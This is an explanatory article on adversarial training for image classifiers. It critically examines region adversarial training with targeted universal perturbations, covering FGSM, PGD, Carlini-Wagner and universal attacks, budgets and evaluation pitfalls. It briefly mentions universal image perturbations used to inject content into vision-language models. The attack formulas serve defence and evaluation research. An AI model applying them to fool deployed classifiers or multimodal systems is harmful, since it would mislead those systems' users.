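# Does adversarial training aimed at regions near the decision boundary protect against attacks not seen in training?

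## What is adversarial training, and what makes an attack unseen?

Adversarial training is a way of making a classifier harder to fool. Developers alter training images so that the classifier gets them wrong, then train it on the altered images with their correct labels. *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) still counts it among the most reliable defences against such alterations, but an attacker can use alterations that nobody trained against. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Using Semantic Information* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) proposes a variant called region adversarial training, which retrains a model on a single alteration shared by most images. It reports that the retrained model also withstood several attacks not used in training. The significance of such a result depends on how much the new attacks differ from the old one, and researchers use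 "unseen" for both small and large differences.

### Classifiers, boundaries and budgets

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 grey pixels and so 784 numbers. One from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, has 3,072. The classifier computes one score per class (both collections have ten classes) and outputs the class with the highest score. Each possible image is a point in a space of 784 or 3,072 dimensions, which the classifier divides into regions, each with its own label. The decision boundary is the set of points where two classes tie for the highest score and the label switches from one to the other.

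An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. In the geometric picture it is the end of a short step across the boundary, a step that a person looking at the image would barely notice. "Slightly" needs a measure, and Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, describe the three in common use. The L0 distance counts the pixels that changed. The L2 distance is ordinary straight-line distance. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single number in the list:

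$$\|x'-x\|_\infty = \max_i |x'_i - x_i|$$

A limit $\varepsilon$ on this last distance, called the perturbation budget, lets the attacker change every pixel, but none by more than $\varepsilon$. A common choice for CIFAR-10 is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, or about 3% of the range. For MNIST it is often 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Carlini and Wagner concede that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

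*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) shows how many pixel changes too small to see can add up to a large change in a model's output. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of $n$ pixels, with weights of average absolute value $m$. An attacker who moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign raises the score by $\varepsilon m n$. The limit on each pixel's change stays the same as images get bigger, but the effect on the score grows with the number of pixels.

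### The attacks

The same paper introduced the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, $y$ for the correct label and $L$ for the loss, a number that measures how badly the model does on this input. For each pixel, the gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction of change that would raise the loss and how fast the loss would rise. FGSM uses only the direction, and changes every pixel by the maximum allowed amount in one step.

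A classifier with only two features shows the step in full. Let its score be $s(x) = 3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.5$, with class A for a positive score and class B for a negative one. The input $x = (0.6,\ 0.5)$ belongs to class A and scores $1.8 - 1.0 - 0.5 = 0.3$, so the classifier gets it right. With the usual logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-s})$, the gradient at this point is about $(-1.28,\ 0.85)$, and its sign is $(-1,\ +1)$. For a budget of 0.1, FGSM gives

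$$x' = (0.6 - 0.1,\ 0.5 + 0.1) = (0.5,\ 0.6)$$

The new score is $1.5 - 1.2 - 0.5 = -0.2$, so the classifier outputs class B. The score fell by 0.5, which is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, $0.1 \times (3+2)$. No change within the budget could have lowered it more. With a budget of 0.05, the score could fall by at most 0.25 and would stay at 0.05 or above, so every attack within that budget would fail, including attacks not yet invented.

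For a linear classifier, then, FGSM finds the worst point within the budget exactly. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on a linear model that tells threes from sevens, and the model's error rate rose from 1.6% on ordinary digits to 99% on FGSM examples at a budget of 0.25. In a deep network, the gradient changes direction as the input moves, so one long step in the starting direction may miss the worst point by a wide margin.

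Projected gradient descent (PGD) deals with this by taking many small steps of size $\alpha$ and recomputing the gradient at each:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

$S$ is the set of allowed perturbations. The projection $\Pi$ brings the result back inside the budget whenever a step leaves it; for L-infinity, it clips each pixel to within $\varepsilon$ of its original value. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from a random point inside the budget and, on CIFAR-10, trained with seven steps of size 2 inside a budget of 8. They also restarted PGD 100,000 times on single images, and it kept reaching nearly the same loss, though at different points. From this they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture does not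 rule out rare points with higher loss that gradients do not lead to.

Other attacks try to change the label with as small a perturbation as possible. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the classifier as linear around the current point, steps to the nearest boundary of that linear model, and repeats until the label changes. In the two-feature example it would move the input by about $(-0.07,\ +0.05)$, much less than FGSM did. The Carlini-Wagner attack (C&W) minimises the size of $\delta$ plus a penalty, $\|\delta\|_p + c\cdot f(x+\delta)$, where $f$ is zero or below exactly when the model outputs the class the attacker wants. It searches over the constant $c$ to find how much weight the penalty needs.

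All of these attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single perturbation $v$ that works on nearly all images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, required that $v$ stay within a size limit and that adding it change the label of at least a share $1-\delta$ of images. On one network for ImageNet, a large photograph dataset, a perturbation of at most 10 out of 255 per pixel changed the label of 93.7% of images that had not been used to compute it.

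AutoAttack is a set of four attacks for testing robustness. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) combined two versions of PGD that need no tuning with two attacks of other designs, FAB and Square Attack. A model gets credit for an image only if it withstands all four, which matters because attacks with similar success rates often succeed on different images.

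### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues wrote adversarial training as one optimisation problem with another inside it:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the allowed perturbation that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the average of those worst-case losses low. FGSM and PGD both approximately solve the inner problem. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained with FGSM, giving equal weight to clean and altered images, and cut one MNIST network's error rate on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%.

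The maximum is inside the average, so each image gets its own worst perturbation. This matches an attacker who can look at an image before altering it. In the two-feature example, the shift $(-0.1,\ +0.1)$ is the worst one for every class A input because the boundary is a straight line. Deep networks need a separate perturbation for each image because their boundaries curve, and the direction to the nearest part of the boundary varies from image to image. Even around a single image, Mądry and colleagues found many separate worst points, at angles close to 90 degrees from one another.

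Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is Better than Free*, describe the resulting loop. For each image, it starts from a zero or random perturbation, takes $N$ gradient steps, clipping after each, and then updates the weights on the altered image. Because the weights will have changed by the next time that image is used, the loop then computes a new perturbation. Training with $N$ steps typically takes about $N$ times as long as ordinary training, and most of the interest in faster substitutes, including shared perturbations, comes from this slowdown.

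### Four senses of "unseen"

An attack may be new to a model only in its algorithm. For example, a model trained on seven-step PGD at a budget of 8 may be tested with AutoAttack at the same budget. The set of allowed images is the same, but AutoAttack searches it differently. Changing only the search method can still lower accuracy. In Pan and Yao's tests on CIFAR-10, a model from standard PGD training classified 48.4% of images correctly under ten-step PGD, 46.3% under fifty-step PGD and 44.3% under AutoAttack.

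An attack with a larger budget can use images that training never covered. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at a budget of 0.3 and found that its accuracy held for smaller budgets but dropped sharply at budgets slightly above 0.3. No training can protect against an attacker who may change each pixel by a little over 0.5, because that attacker can turn any MNIST digit into the same uniform grey square, which has no correct label.

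Changing the norm changes the shape of the allowed set. On MNIST, an attacker with an L2 budget of 4.5 can turn 20 pixels from black to white, since $\sqrt{20} \approx 4.47$, but an attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.3 can't change even one pixel that much. The L-infinity attacker can instead shift all 784 pixels by 0.3, which is an L2 distance of 8.4 and far outside the L2 budget. Neither set contains the other, so robustness in one norm does not guarantee robustness to every attack allowed under the other. It may still help in practice, as the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues kept quite good accuracy under PGD attacks with an L2 budget of 4.5.

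Other changes, such as rotation or fog, exceed any small pixel budget. Sliding a handwritten digit one pixel to the left turns some pixels at the edge of the stroke from black to white, a change of nearly 1.0, although nobody would misread the digit. Fog brightens large areas of a photograph by far more than 8 out of 255. Training a model against tiny pixel changes gives no logical reason to expect it to cope with these.

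Wang and colleagues list FGSM, universal perturbations, PGD and C&W as attacks in their abstract. All are new algorithms relative to the perturbation used in retraining, but none resembles an image distortion such as fog.

### What robustness to a whole budget includes

When the budget stays fixed, set inclusion settles a good deal. If no perturbation in $S$ fools a model on a given image, no attack confined to $S$ can fool it there, whatever its algorithm. That covers universal attacks too. Mummadi, Brox and Metzen (2018), in *Defending Against Universal Perturbations With Shared Adversarial Training*, give a short proof in terms of average loss:

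$$\max_{\delta\in S}\ \mathbb{E}\big[L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\big]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The attacker on the left must pick one perturbation for all images, while the attacker on the right can pick a different one for each image. The second attacker can still use the best shared perturbation on every image, so it never does worse than the first.

The converse is false, as the two-feature classifier shows if we add a second input, from class B, with a score of $-0.3$. A shared perturbation moves both scores by the same amount, so it cannot push one below zero and the other above it. Even the worst shared perturbation therefore leaves one of the two inputs correctly classified. An attacker who perturbs each input separately, with the same budget of 0.1, fools the classifier on both.

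Real networks show the same gap. Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 model against a shared perturbation that they updated along with the weights. The model classified 91.8% of images correctly under a universal attack but 17.2% under PGD computed separately for each image. A model given ordinary PGD training scored 86.1% under the universal attack and 45.8% under PGD.

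The inclusion argument has two conditions. The first is that the new attack must stay within the old budget, and universal attacks often get a larger one. Shafahi and colleagues note that on ImageNet, researchers commonly allow universal attacks 10 out of 255, while 2 is often enough for an attack on a single image. The second is that the model must be robust to every perturbation in $S$. Nobody can check them all for a large network, so tests measure robust accuracy under a particular attack, and a better attack can only lower that figure. A model that withstands FGSM may fail against PGD at the same budget, which doesn't contradict the argument because the model was never robust to all of $S$.

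### White-box attacks and transferred examples

The model the attacker worked on matters, as well as the algorithm and the budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model under test, including its weights, and computes the perturbation against it. A transferred example is computed against another model, such as an independent copy or the same network before retraining. Adversarial examples often carry over between models, so transfer is a fair test, but it is usually much easier to pass than a white-box test.

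The two-feature classifier shows why. Suppose retraining changes its score to $2x_1 + 2x_2 - 2$. The original input $(0.6,\ 0.5)$ now scores 0.2, still class A. The old adversarial example $(0.5,\ 0.6)$ also scores 0.2, so the old attack no longer works, and a tester who tried only that example would report that retraining had succeeded. But a new FGSM step against the retrained weights moves the input to $(0.5,\ 0.4)$, which scores $-0.2$ and is misclassified. Retraining changed the boundary so that the old perturbation no longer crosses it, but a perturbation of the same size in another direction does.

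On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images. Its accuracy was 86.0% on PGD examples transferred from an ordinarily trained copy, 64.2% on examples from an independently trained robust copy, and 45.8% under white-box PGD. Even for this robust model, accuracy on the easiest transfer test was nearly double the white-box accuracy. The gap was far wider for the model that Shafahi and colleagues trained on a shared perturbation, which had an accuracy of 90.0% on examples transferred from an ordinary model and 17.2% under white-box PGD.

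Retraining on a fixed set of perturbations can cause this failure. The 2016 work on universal perturbations computed ten of them, trained the network for five more passes on images carrying them, and then computed a new universal perturbation against the retrained network. The new perturbation changed the label of 76.2% of images, compared with 93.7% before the retraining. Mummadi and colleagues suspect that models in experiments of this kind overfit to the perturbations in the set, which stay the same while the weights change.

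White-box access doesn't guarantee a hard test either. Some defences leave the model with gradients that are useless to an attacker, so PGD fails even though adversarial examples exist close to the input. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference that claimed white-box robustness without a formal proof, and found that seven relied on this effect. Against such a model, a transferred example can be more effective than a white-box attack, because the attacker computed it on another model whose gradients were useful.

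## How does region adversarial training work?

Some misclassifications do more harm than others. For example, a malware detector does more harm by passing a malicious program, which lets an attacker in, than by flagging a harmless one, which mostly wastes time. Standard adversarial training treats all misclassifications alike, and it is slow because it computes a separate attack for every training input. Wang and colleagues tried to fix both problems. In their method, the user chooses one class, computes a single perturbation that pushes most images into that class, and retrains the network on images with that perturbation added.

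*Cost-Sensitive Robustness against Adversarial Examples* (2018) had already formalised unequal harm with a cost matrix $C$, in which the entry $C_{jk}$ is the harm done when an attacker turns an input of class $j$ into class $k$. An input counts as robust only if a proven bound rules out every class with a nonzero cost. In those terms, region adversarial training for a class $t$ puts a cost only on column $t$, so the only errors that count are those that turn another class into $t$. Errors on inputs of class $t$ itself are therefore ignored. For the malware detector, $t$ would be "benign".

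Region adversarial training offers no proof of this kind, unlike the method in *Provably Cost-Sensitive Adversarial Defense via Randomized Smoothing* (2023), which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. *Adversarial Learning with Cost-Sensitive Classes* (2021) is closer to Wang and colleagues' method because it gives chosen classes priority during adversarial training and relies on experiments. It reports success with LeNet, a small early image network, but warns that the method may fail on more complicated datasets.

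### Computing the perturbation

A targeted universal perturbation (TUP) $r$ for class $t$ must satisfy two constraints:

$$\|r\|_\infty \le \eta, \qquad P_x\big(\hat f(x+r)=t\big)\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the network's predicted class for image $x$. The first constraint limits the size of $r$ to the perturbation budget $\eta$. The second requires that adding $r$ make the network classify at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of images as class $t$. With $\delta = 0.2$, for example, the perturbation has to work on at least 80% of images.

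Algorithm 1 of Wang and colleagues builds $r$ from a set $X$ of training images that the network does not already assign to $t$:

1. Set $r = 0$ and shuffle $X$.
2. Add $r$ to the next image $x_i$. If the network now outputs $t$, move on to the following image.
3. If it does not, compute the smallest extra push that makes it do so:

$$\Delta r_i = \arg\min_\sigma \|\sigma\|_\infty \quad \text{subject to} \quad \hat f(x_i + r + \sigma) = t$$

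4. Add $\Delta r_i$ to $r$. At every $k$-th image, also project $r$ back inside the budget, which means clipping each of its entries to between $-\eta$ and $\eta$.
5. After a full pass, measure the share of images in $X$ that $r$ sends to $t$. Stop if it is at least $1-\delta$. Otherwise shuffle $X$ and make another pass.

Step 3 is the hard part because a deep network has no formula for the nearest point of a given class. The algorithm approximates that point using an existing optimiser, such as the Carlini-Wagner attack.

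Wang and colleagues based their method on the algorithm that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used for universal perturbations. The original algorithm finds the smallest push, in L2 distance, that reaches a boundary with any other class, and applies the projection after every push. It doesn't favour any particular class, yet most of the perturbed images ended up with a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suggested that these labels occupy large regions of image space. In Wang and colleagues' version, the user chooses the target class.

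An example with two-pixel images shows how the pushes accumulate. Let an image belong to class $t$ when $x_1 + x_2 \ge 1$, and let $X$ contain the images $(0.2,\ 0.4)$ and $(0.1,\ 0.3)$. With $\eta = 0.25$ and $k = 2$, clipping happens at the second image.

The first image sums to 0.6 and needs another 0.4 to reach the boundary at 1. The smallest push, measured by its largest entry, splits this amount evenly, so $r$ becomes $(0.2,\ 0.2)$. Adding $r$ to the second image gives $(0.3,\ 0.5)$, which sums to 0.8. A further push of $(0.1,\ 0.1)$ brings that sum to 1 and makes $r$ equal to $(0.3,\ 0.3)$. Both images are now in class $t$, with sums of 1.2 and 1.0. But the budget is 0.25, so $r$ is clipped to $(0.25,\ 0.25)$. The first image then sums to 1.1 and stays in class $t$, while the second sums to 0.9 and falls back across the boundary.

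The success rate is 50%. If the user asked for 80%, the algorithm makes another pass, pushes the second image back over the line, clips $r$ again and gets the same result. It repeats this forever because no perturbation within the budget can raise the second image's sum above 0.9. Wang and colleagues saw something similar in real networks. When they made $\eta$ very small, the success rate oscillated far below the level they wanted.

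The algorithm can fail even with an unlimited budget because it is greedy. It chooses each push to move one image into the target class, without considering the effect on the others. Suppose images have a single pixel, class $t$ covers the values from 0.4 to 0.6, and $X$ contains images at 0.2 and 0.8. The first image needs a push of $+0.2$. That moves the second image to 1.0, so it needs a push of $-0.4$ to get back to 0.6. The total push $r$ is now $-0.2$, which puts the first image at 0, and the cycle starts again. Wang and colleagues state that their algorithm is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

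In their pseudocode, if the $k$-th image is already in class $t$, the algorithm skips both the push and the clip, so a literal implementation could return a perturbation larger than $\eta$.

TUPs were not the first perturbations of this kind. Sarkar, Mahbub and Bansal (2017), in *UPSET and ANGRI*, had already generated universal perturbations for chosen target classes. Hirano and Takemoto (2019), in *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, used an image-by-image loop much like Algorithm 1, but computed each push with a targeted version of FGSM. *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations* (2021) drops the image-by-image loop and uses PGD to minimise the average loss towards the target:

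$$\min_{r}\ \mathbb{E}_x\big[L(f(x+r),\,t)\big] \quad \text{subject to } r \text{ staying within the budget}$$

Each step then follows the average gradient over a batch of images, so the result is a compromise between the images and doesn't depend on their order in the batch. Region adversarial training differs mainly in how it uses the perturbation.

### How strong are TUPs as attacks?

Wang and colleagues trained five small convolutional networks on MNIST and five on CIFAR-10. The networks for each dataset differed only in architecture or starting weights. For most experiments, they computed each TUP on 10,000 training images and clipped once per pass ($k$ equal to the size of $X$). They set $\eta$ to 0.1 for CIFAR-10 and 0.8 for MNIST.

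Those budgets are large. The paper describes CIFAR-10 pixels as running from 0 to 255, but a limit of 0.1 makes sense only if they were rescaled to a range of 1. On that scale, 0.1 is about 25 out of 255, three times the common budget of 8. On MNIST, the usual limit is 0.3, and a change of 0.8 takes a pixel most of the way from black to white. A limit of 0.8 barely restricts a TUP, though a TUP need not use its whole budget, and Wang and colleagues call most of theirs nearly imperceptible.

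Computing a TUP takes few images. The table gives the share of validation images that were classified as the target class. None of these images were used to compute the perturbation. Each figure is an average over ten runs with randomly chosen targets.

| Images used to compute the TUP | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 69.37% | 81.79% |
| 200 | 88.88% | 83.57% |
| 500 | 95.09% | 93.32% |
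| 1,000 | 98.67% | 96.34% |
| 5,000 | 99.85% | 97.47% |
| 9,000 | 99.94% | 99.26% |

Ten images per class were enough to move more than two-thirds of new CIFAR-10 images into a chosen class. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had also needed few images on ImageNet, where 500, fewer than one per class, gave a perturbation that changed the label of over 30% of new images. But the figures in the table come from runs without projection, which would have limited the size of the perturbation. Without that limit, a perturbation can grow until it works, degrading the image, so these percentages do not measure how well an attack would work under a size limit.

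Other measurements by Wang and colleagues suggest that the amount of data matters more than it appears to in the table. Before any retraining, their main CIFAR-10 network classified 22.5% of test images correctly under TUPs computed from 1,000 images, averaged over the ten target classes. With 9,000 images, the average fell to 11.1%, compared with 15.9% under FGSM. For every target class, the TUP was a weaker attack than FGSM with 1,000 images and a stronger one with 9,000.

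The clipping interval has a modest effect. With "frog" as the target and 3,000 images in $X$, clipping at every 100th image gave a success rate of 97.61% on validation images. Clipping once per pass gave 92.66% and took slightly more than half as long. More frequent clipping probably does better because later pushes can make up for some of what a clip removed, while no pushes follow a clip at the very end. Raising $\eta$ from 0.08 to 0.15 steadily increased the success rate, but raising it further to 0.5 did not, perhaps because the summed pushes rarely grew that large.

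How impressive these rates are depends on the task. *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020) trained a network to produce targeted universal perturbations for ImageNet. With their size limited to 10 out of 255, the perturbations sent an average of 66.57% of images to the target class across ten randomly chosen classes, against 52.0% for an earlier method. This is lower than the rate TUPs reach on CIFAR-10, but the size limit was much tighter and ImageNet has a thousand classes.

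Making a model predict a chosen class is also harder than causing just any error. When Wang and colleagues compared 100 examples for each pair of source and target class, FGSM did about as well as the TUPs at causing some error, but poorly at causing the intended one. The gap can be very large for models with open-ended output. *VisInject* (Liu and Lao, 2026) tested universal image perturbations on four vision-language models, which answer in text. The perturbations disturbed 66.4% of 6,615 responses, but the attacker's chosen content appeared in any form in only 0.756%.

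TUPs also work, less reliably, on networks other than the one used to compute them. This matters because Wang and colleagues assume an attacker who can query the network and has some of its training data, but doesn't know its architecture or weights. Since finding the smallest push in step 3 normally requires gradients, the attacker would have to compute the TUP on their own network and hope that it transfers. On average, a TUP computed on one network sent 63% of images to the target class on another MNIST network and 42% on another CIFAR-10 network. Individual pairs of networks ranged from 36% to 81% on MNIST and from 26% to 63% on CIFAR-10. On one of the CIFAR-10 networks, no transferred TUP succeeded on more than 33% of images.

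### Retraining on the perturbation

Region adversarial training takes the finished TUP, here written $r_t$, and minimises the following loss over the network's weights $\theta$:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_{\hat f(x_i)=t} L(\theta,\, x_i,\, y_i)\ +\ \sum_{\hat f(x_i)\neq t} L(\theta,\, x_i + r_t,\, y_i)$$

The first sum is the ordinary loss on images that the original network assigned to class $t$. The second is the loss on all other images, with the perturbation added and the correct labels $y_i$ kept. The network therefore has to learn to classify a cat image as a cat even when the frog perturbation is added.

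Unlike this formula, Algorithm 2, the step-by-step version, randomly splits the images outside class $t$ into two equal halves and perturbs only one. But according to the description of the experiments, the TUP was added to all images outside class $t$. The choice affects accuracy on ordinary images because, if the formula is taken literally, the network sees hardly any clean images from the nine other classes during retraining.

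Both versions may allow a shortcut. Images assigned to class $t$ never carry the perturbation $r_t$, so its presence is strong evidence that the answer is not $t$. A network could reduce its loss by learning to lower the score for $t$ whenever it detects $r_t$, without becoming more robust to other attacks.

Wang and colleagues derive their loss from the min-max problem of standard adversarial training. They start with the maximum, over perturbations, of the two sums together. The first sum contains no perturbation, so they move it outside the maximum. They treat $r_t$ as a way of maximising the second sum and use it in place of the maximum. In the experiments, they used TUPs already computed for the original networks and did not update them during retraining, although the pseudocode computes TUPs inside the training loop.

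This replaces the inner maximum with the loss under a fixed perturbation, $r_t$. Sample-by-sample training tries to lower the loss under each image's worst perturbation, and the universal adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues does the same for the worst shared perturbation. Region adversarial training tries to lower only the loss under $r_t$. By the inequality of Mummadi and colleagues, the other two losses are at least as high for any $r_t$ within the budget, and lowering the loss under $r_t$ does not guarantee that they fall too. Even before retraining, $r_t$ need not be the worst shared perturbation, because the algorithm chose it to reach class $t$, not to raise the loss.

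There may be many other shared perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues shuffled their images in different ways and obtained five universal perturbations for one network that were almost at right angles to one another. Fixing the target class seems to reduce this variety, since Wang and colleagues found that TUPs for the same class looked much alike whether they came from 1,000 images or 9,000. But they retrained each network with the TUP for only one of the ten target classes, and left the use of several at once to future work.

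*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) describes a later method that trains against universal perturbations and also builds them separately for each class, on the grounds that an untargeted perturbation includes excess changes related to other classes. The method keeps the maximization in the min-max problem. To save time, it runs the inner and outer loops as two parallel processes instead of freezing the inner one.

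In the two-pixel example, the frozen perturbation after clipping, $r_t = (0.25,\ 0.25)$, moves the first image to $(0.45,\ 0.65)$, where the sum is 1.1. This is some way past the boundary, so images with a TUP added are not necessarily close to it. To classify the perturbed image correctly, the network has to exclude that point from class $t$. It could move the whole boundary out to $x_1 + x_2 = 1.2$, though clean images of class $t$ with a sum of, say, 1.3 would keep it from going much further. With the boundary there, no attack with a budget of 0.25 could push either image into class $t$, because such an attack raises the sum by at most 0.5.

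A deep network could also bend the boundary just around $(0.45,\ 0.65)$ and leave the rest of it unchanged. The perturbation $(0.25,\ 0.15)$, which is within the same budget, would then still move the first image to $(0.45,\ 0.55)$, in class $t$. The training loss on the perturbed image at $(0.45,\ 0.65)$ can be equally low in both cases.

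## What did its authors test, and what do the results show?

Testing whether retraining moved the whole boundary or only the parts near the perturbed images requires perturbations other than $r_t$. Wang and colleagues tested FGSM in the first version of their paper (August 2020) and added universal perturbations, PGD and C&W in the revised version (June 2021). They report large gains, but the interpretation of those gains depends on details of the attacks, especially which network supplied the gradients and how large the perturbations could be.

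### The reported gains

The networks were modelled on LeNet. Each retraining run dealt with one target class and lasted 50 epochs (full passes through the training data).

| | CIFAR-10 | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on clean images, original network | 77.74% | 99.34% |
| Accuracy on TUP images before retraining, average | 10.34% | 3.09% |
| Accuracy on TUP images after retraining | over 72% for every target class | over 98% |
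| Average gain in accuracy under FGSM (2020 version) | 50.17 points | 91.52 points |

The TUP scores in the third row are striking, but they come from the easiest test in the paper. Each network had already trained on the same TUP for 50 epochs, so the scores measure robustness to a pattern that had appeared thousands of times in training.

Those scores are also close to the accuracy on clean images, within 6 points on CIFAR-10 and within 1.4 on MNIST. Worst-case attacks usually reduce accuracy by more than that, even in networks trained to resist them. Mądry and colleagues' PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network lost almost half its accuracy under white-box PGD, though hardly any on examples transferred from an ordinary network. A network could get scores like those in the third row by learning, in effect, to subtract one fixed pattern, $r_t$, whenever it was present. It would then classify $x + r_t$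 as accurately as $x$, but it would be no more robust to anything else.

The FGSM gains are harder to dismiss, because FGSM computes a different perturbation for each image and subtracting $r_t$ would not undo it. Average accuracy on MNIST rose by 91.52 points, so it must have been below 8.5% before retraining and above 91.5% after it. On CIFAR-10, if accuracy started at the 15.9% that the main network scored under FGSM, the retrained networks averaged about 66%. So the effect of retraining goes beyond the one pattern. Wang and colleagues stress in their abstract that FGSM examples have "a completely different pattern" from anything in the retraining data.

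For the attacks added in 2021, they plot the accuracies after retraining but do not give the numbers. They also use a chart to compare region adversarial training with FGSM training. Accuracy under PGD and C&W rose from zero to above zero after retraining.

### Old examples or new ones?

Wang and colleagues altered each PGD and C&W example until it fooled the original network, so accuracy before retraining would have been zero for any network.

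If they had applied the same rule to the retrained network, accuracy should have been zero again. An attacker who can alter an image without limit will eventually succeed, if only by turning it into a real image of another class. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a guide to testing defences, therefore recommends that testers of unbounded attacks report how large the perturbation had to be. The success rate is uninformative because it should always be 100%.

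The most likely explanation for an accuracy above zero is that Wang and colleagues tested the retrained network on examples they had made against the original one. If so, the test used transferred examples and does not show whether new PGD or C&W examples, made against the retrained network, would fool it.

This is an inference. They may instead have rerun both attacks on the retrained network and stopped on some images after a certain number of steps or at a certain perturbation size. That would be white-box evidence, but its strength would depend on when they stopped, because an attack that stops early can make almost any network look robust.

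The same reasoning does not work for FGSM, which takes one step of fixed size. Some images are still classified correctly after that step, even by an undefended network, so accuracy is above zero whichever network supplied the gradient. The text does not specify which network that was or the size of the step.

This matters because a network can withstand old adversarial examples and still fail against new ones with perturbations of the same size. This happened with the model that Shafahi and colleagues trained on a shared perturbation.

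Old examples can also fail for reasons unrelated to defence. Wang and colleagues' TUPs worked much less often when moved to another undefended network that differed only in architecture or starting weights. The effect should be smaller for a retrained network, which starts from the original's weights and so probably stays more similar to it than an independent network would. But some of the reported gain may come simply from the network having changed.

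To measure that part, one could use a control: retrain the original network for 50 epochs on clean images, or on images with random noise of the same size as the TUP, and test it on the same FGSM, PGD and C&W examples. The comparison with FGSM training cannot measure it, because FGSM training is itself a defence.

### Budgets that no classifier can withstand

The size limits would be a problem even if every attack had been white-box. On MNIST, the TUPs had a limit of $\eta = 0.8$. With pixels on the usual scale from 0 to 1, any limit of 0.5 or more lets an attack turn every test image into the same mid-grey square. The classifier gives that square a single label, which is right for about one image in ten when the ten classes are roughly equal in size. Carlini and colleagues use as a sanity check the fact that no defence can do better than random guessing at a limit of 0.5. *Lower Bounds on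 Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (2019) likewise finds that the best possible accuracy for two classes at 0.5 is 50%.

With a limit of 0.8 per pixel, the attacker can turn one digit into another as well as erase it. For example, the attacker can move each pixel in an image of a 3 towards the matching pixel in an image of a 7, by at most 0.8. Pixels that are white only in the 3 drop from 1 to 0.2, and pixels that are white only in the 7 rise from 0 to 0.8. The result is a bright 7 with a faint trace of a 3 behind it. Anyone would read it as a 7, so a classifier that still output 3 would be wrong.

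So the score of over 98% is accuracy against one of the perturbations the stated budget allows, not worst-case accuracy over all of them.

The retrained networks might still be robust at a smaller budget, such as 0.3. To check, one could plot their accuracy against the budget, as Carlini and colleagues advise, computing a new attack at each point. On MNIST, accuracy must fall to the level of guessing by a budget of 0.5 if the attack works properly.

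On CIFAR-10, the limit of $\eta = 0.1$ does not lead to an impossibility. Two images with different labels can be made to coincide only if the attacker can move each of them at least half the distance between them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, searched for the closest pairs of this kind, measuring distance by the largest change to any pixel:

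| | Smallest distance between training images with different labels | Half that distance | Limit on the TUPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.737 | 0.369 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.212 | 0.106 | 0.1 |

The CIFAR-10 limit is just below the size at which attacks could turn the closest two training images with different labels into the same image, so a classifier can exist that withstands every attack within the limit on these training images. *Boosting the Certified Robustness of L-infinity Distance Nets* (2021) constructs one from units that compute distances, but it works much like looking up the nearest stored image and may not do well on new images. The MNIST limit is so far above the threshold that an attacker could turn one training digit exactly into another with a different label.

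Practical results give reason to doubt that 72% is worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10. In Pan and Yao's tests, standard PGD training gave 44.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at the common budget of 8/255. A LeNet-style network that kept more than 72% accuracy against every perturbation of up to 0.1 would beat that by 28 points at about three times the budget. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* reports that defences up to 2019 had shown robustness on CIFAR-10 only for budgets up to 0.1, although robustness at 0.2 was still possible in principle for the pair of classes it studied.

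The comparison assumes that Wang and colleagues rescaled pixel values to between 0 and 1, which is unclear from the paper. If the values ran from $-1$ to 1, as in some code, a limit of 0.1 would be about 13 out of 255, still more than the commonly used 8.

### An attack aimed at one class

The FGSM in these tests was the targeted variant. The ordinary version raises the loss for the correct label $y$. The targeted one lowers the loss for a chosen wrong label $t$:

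$$x' = x - \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

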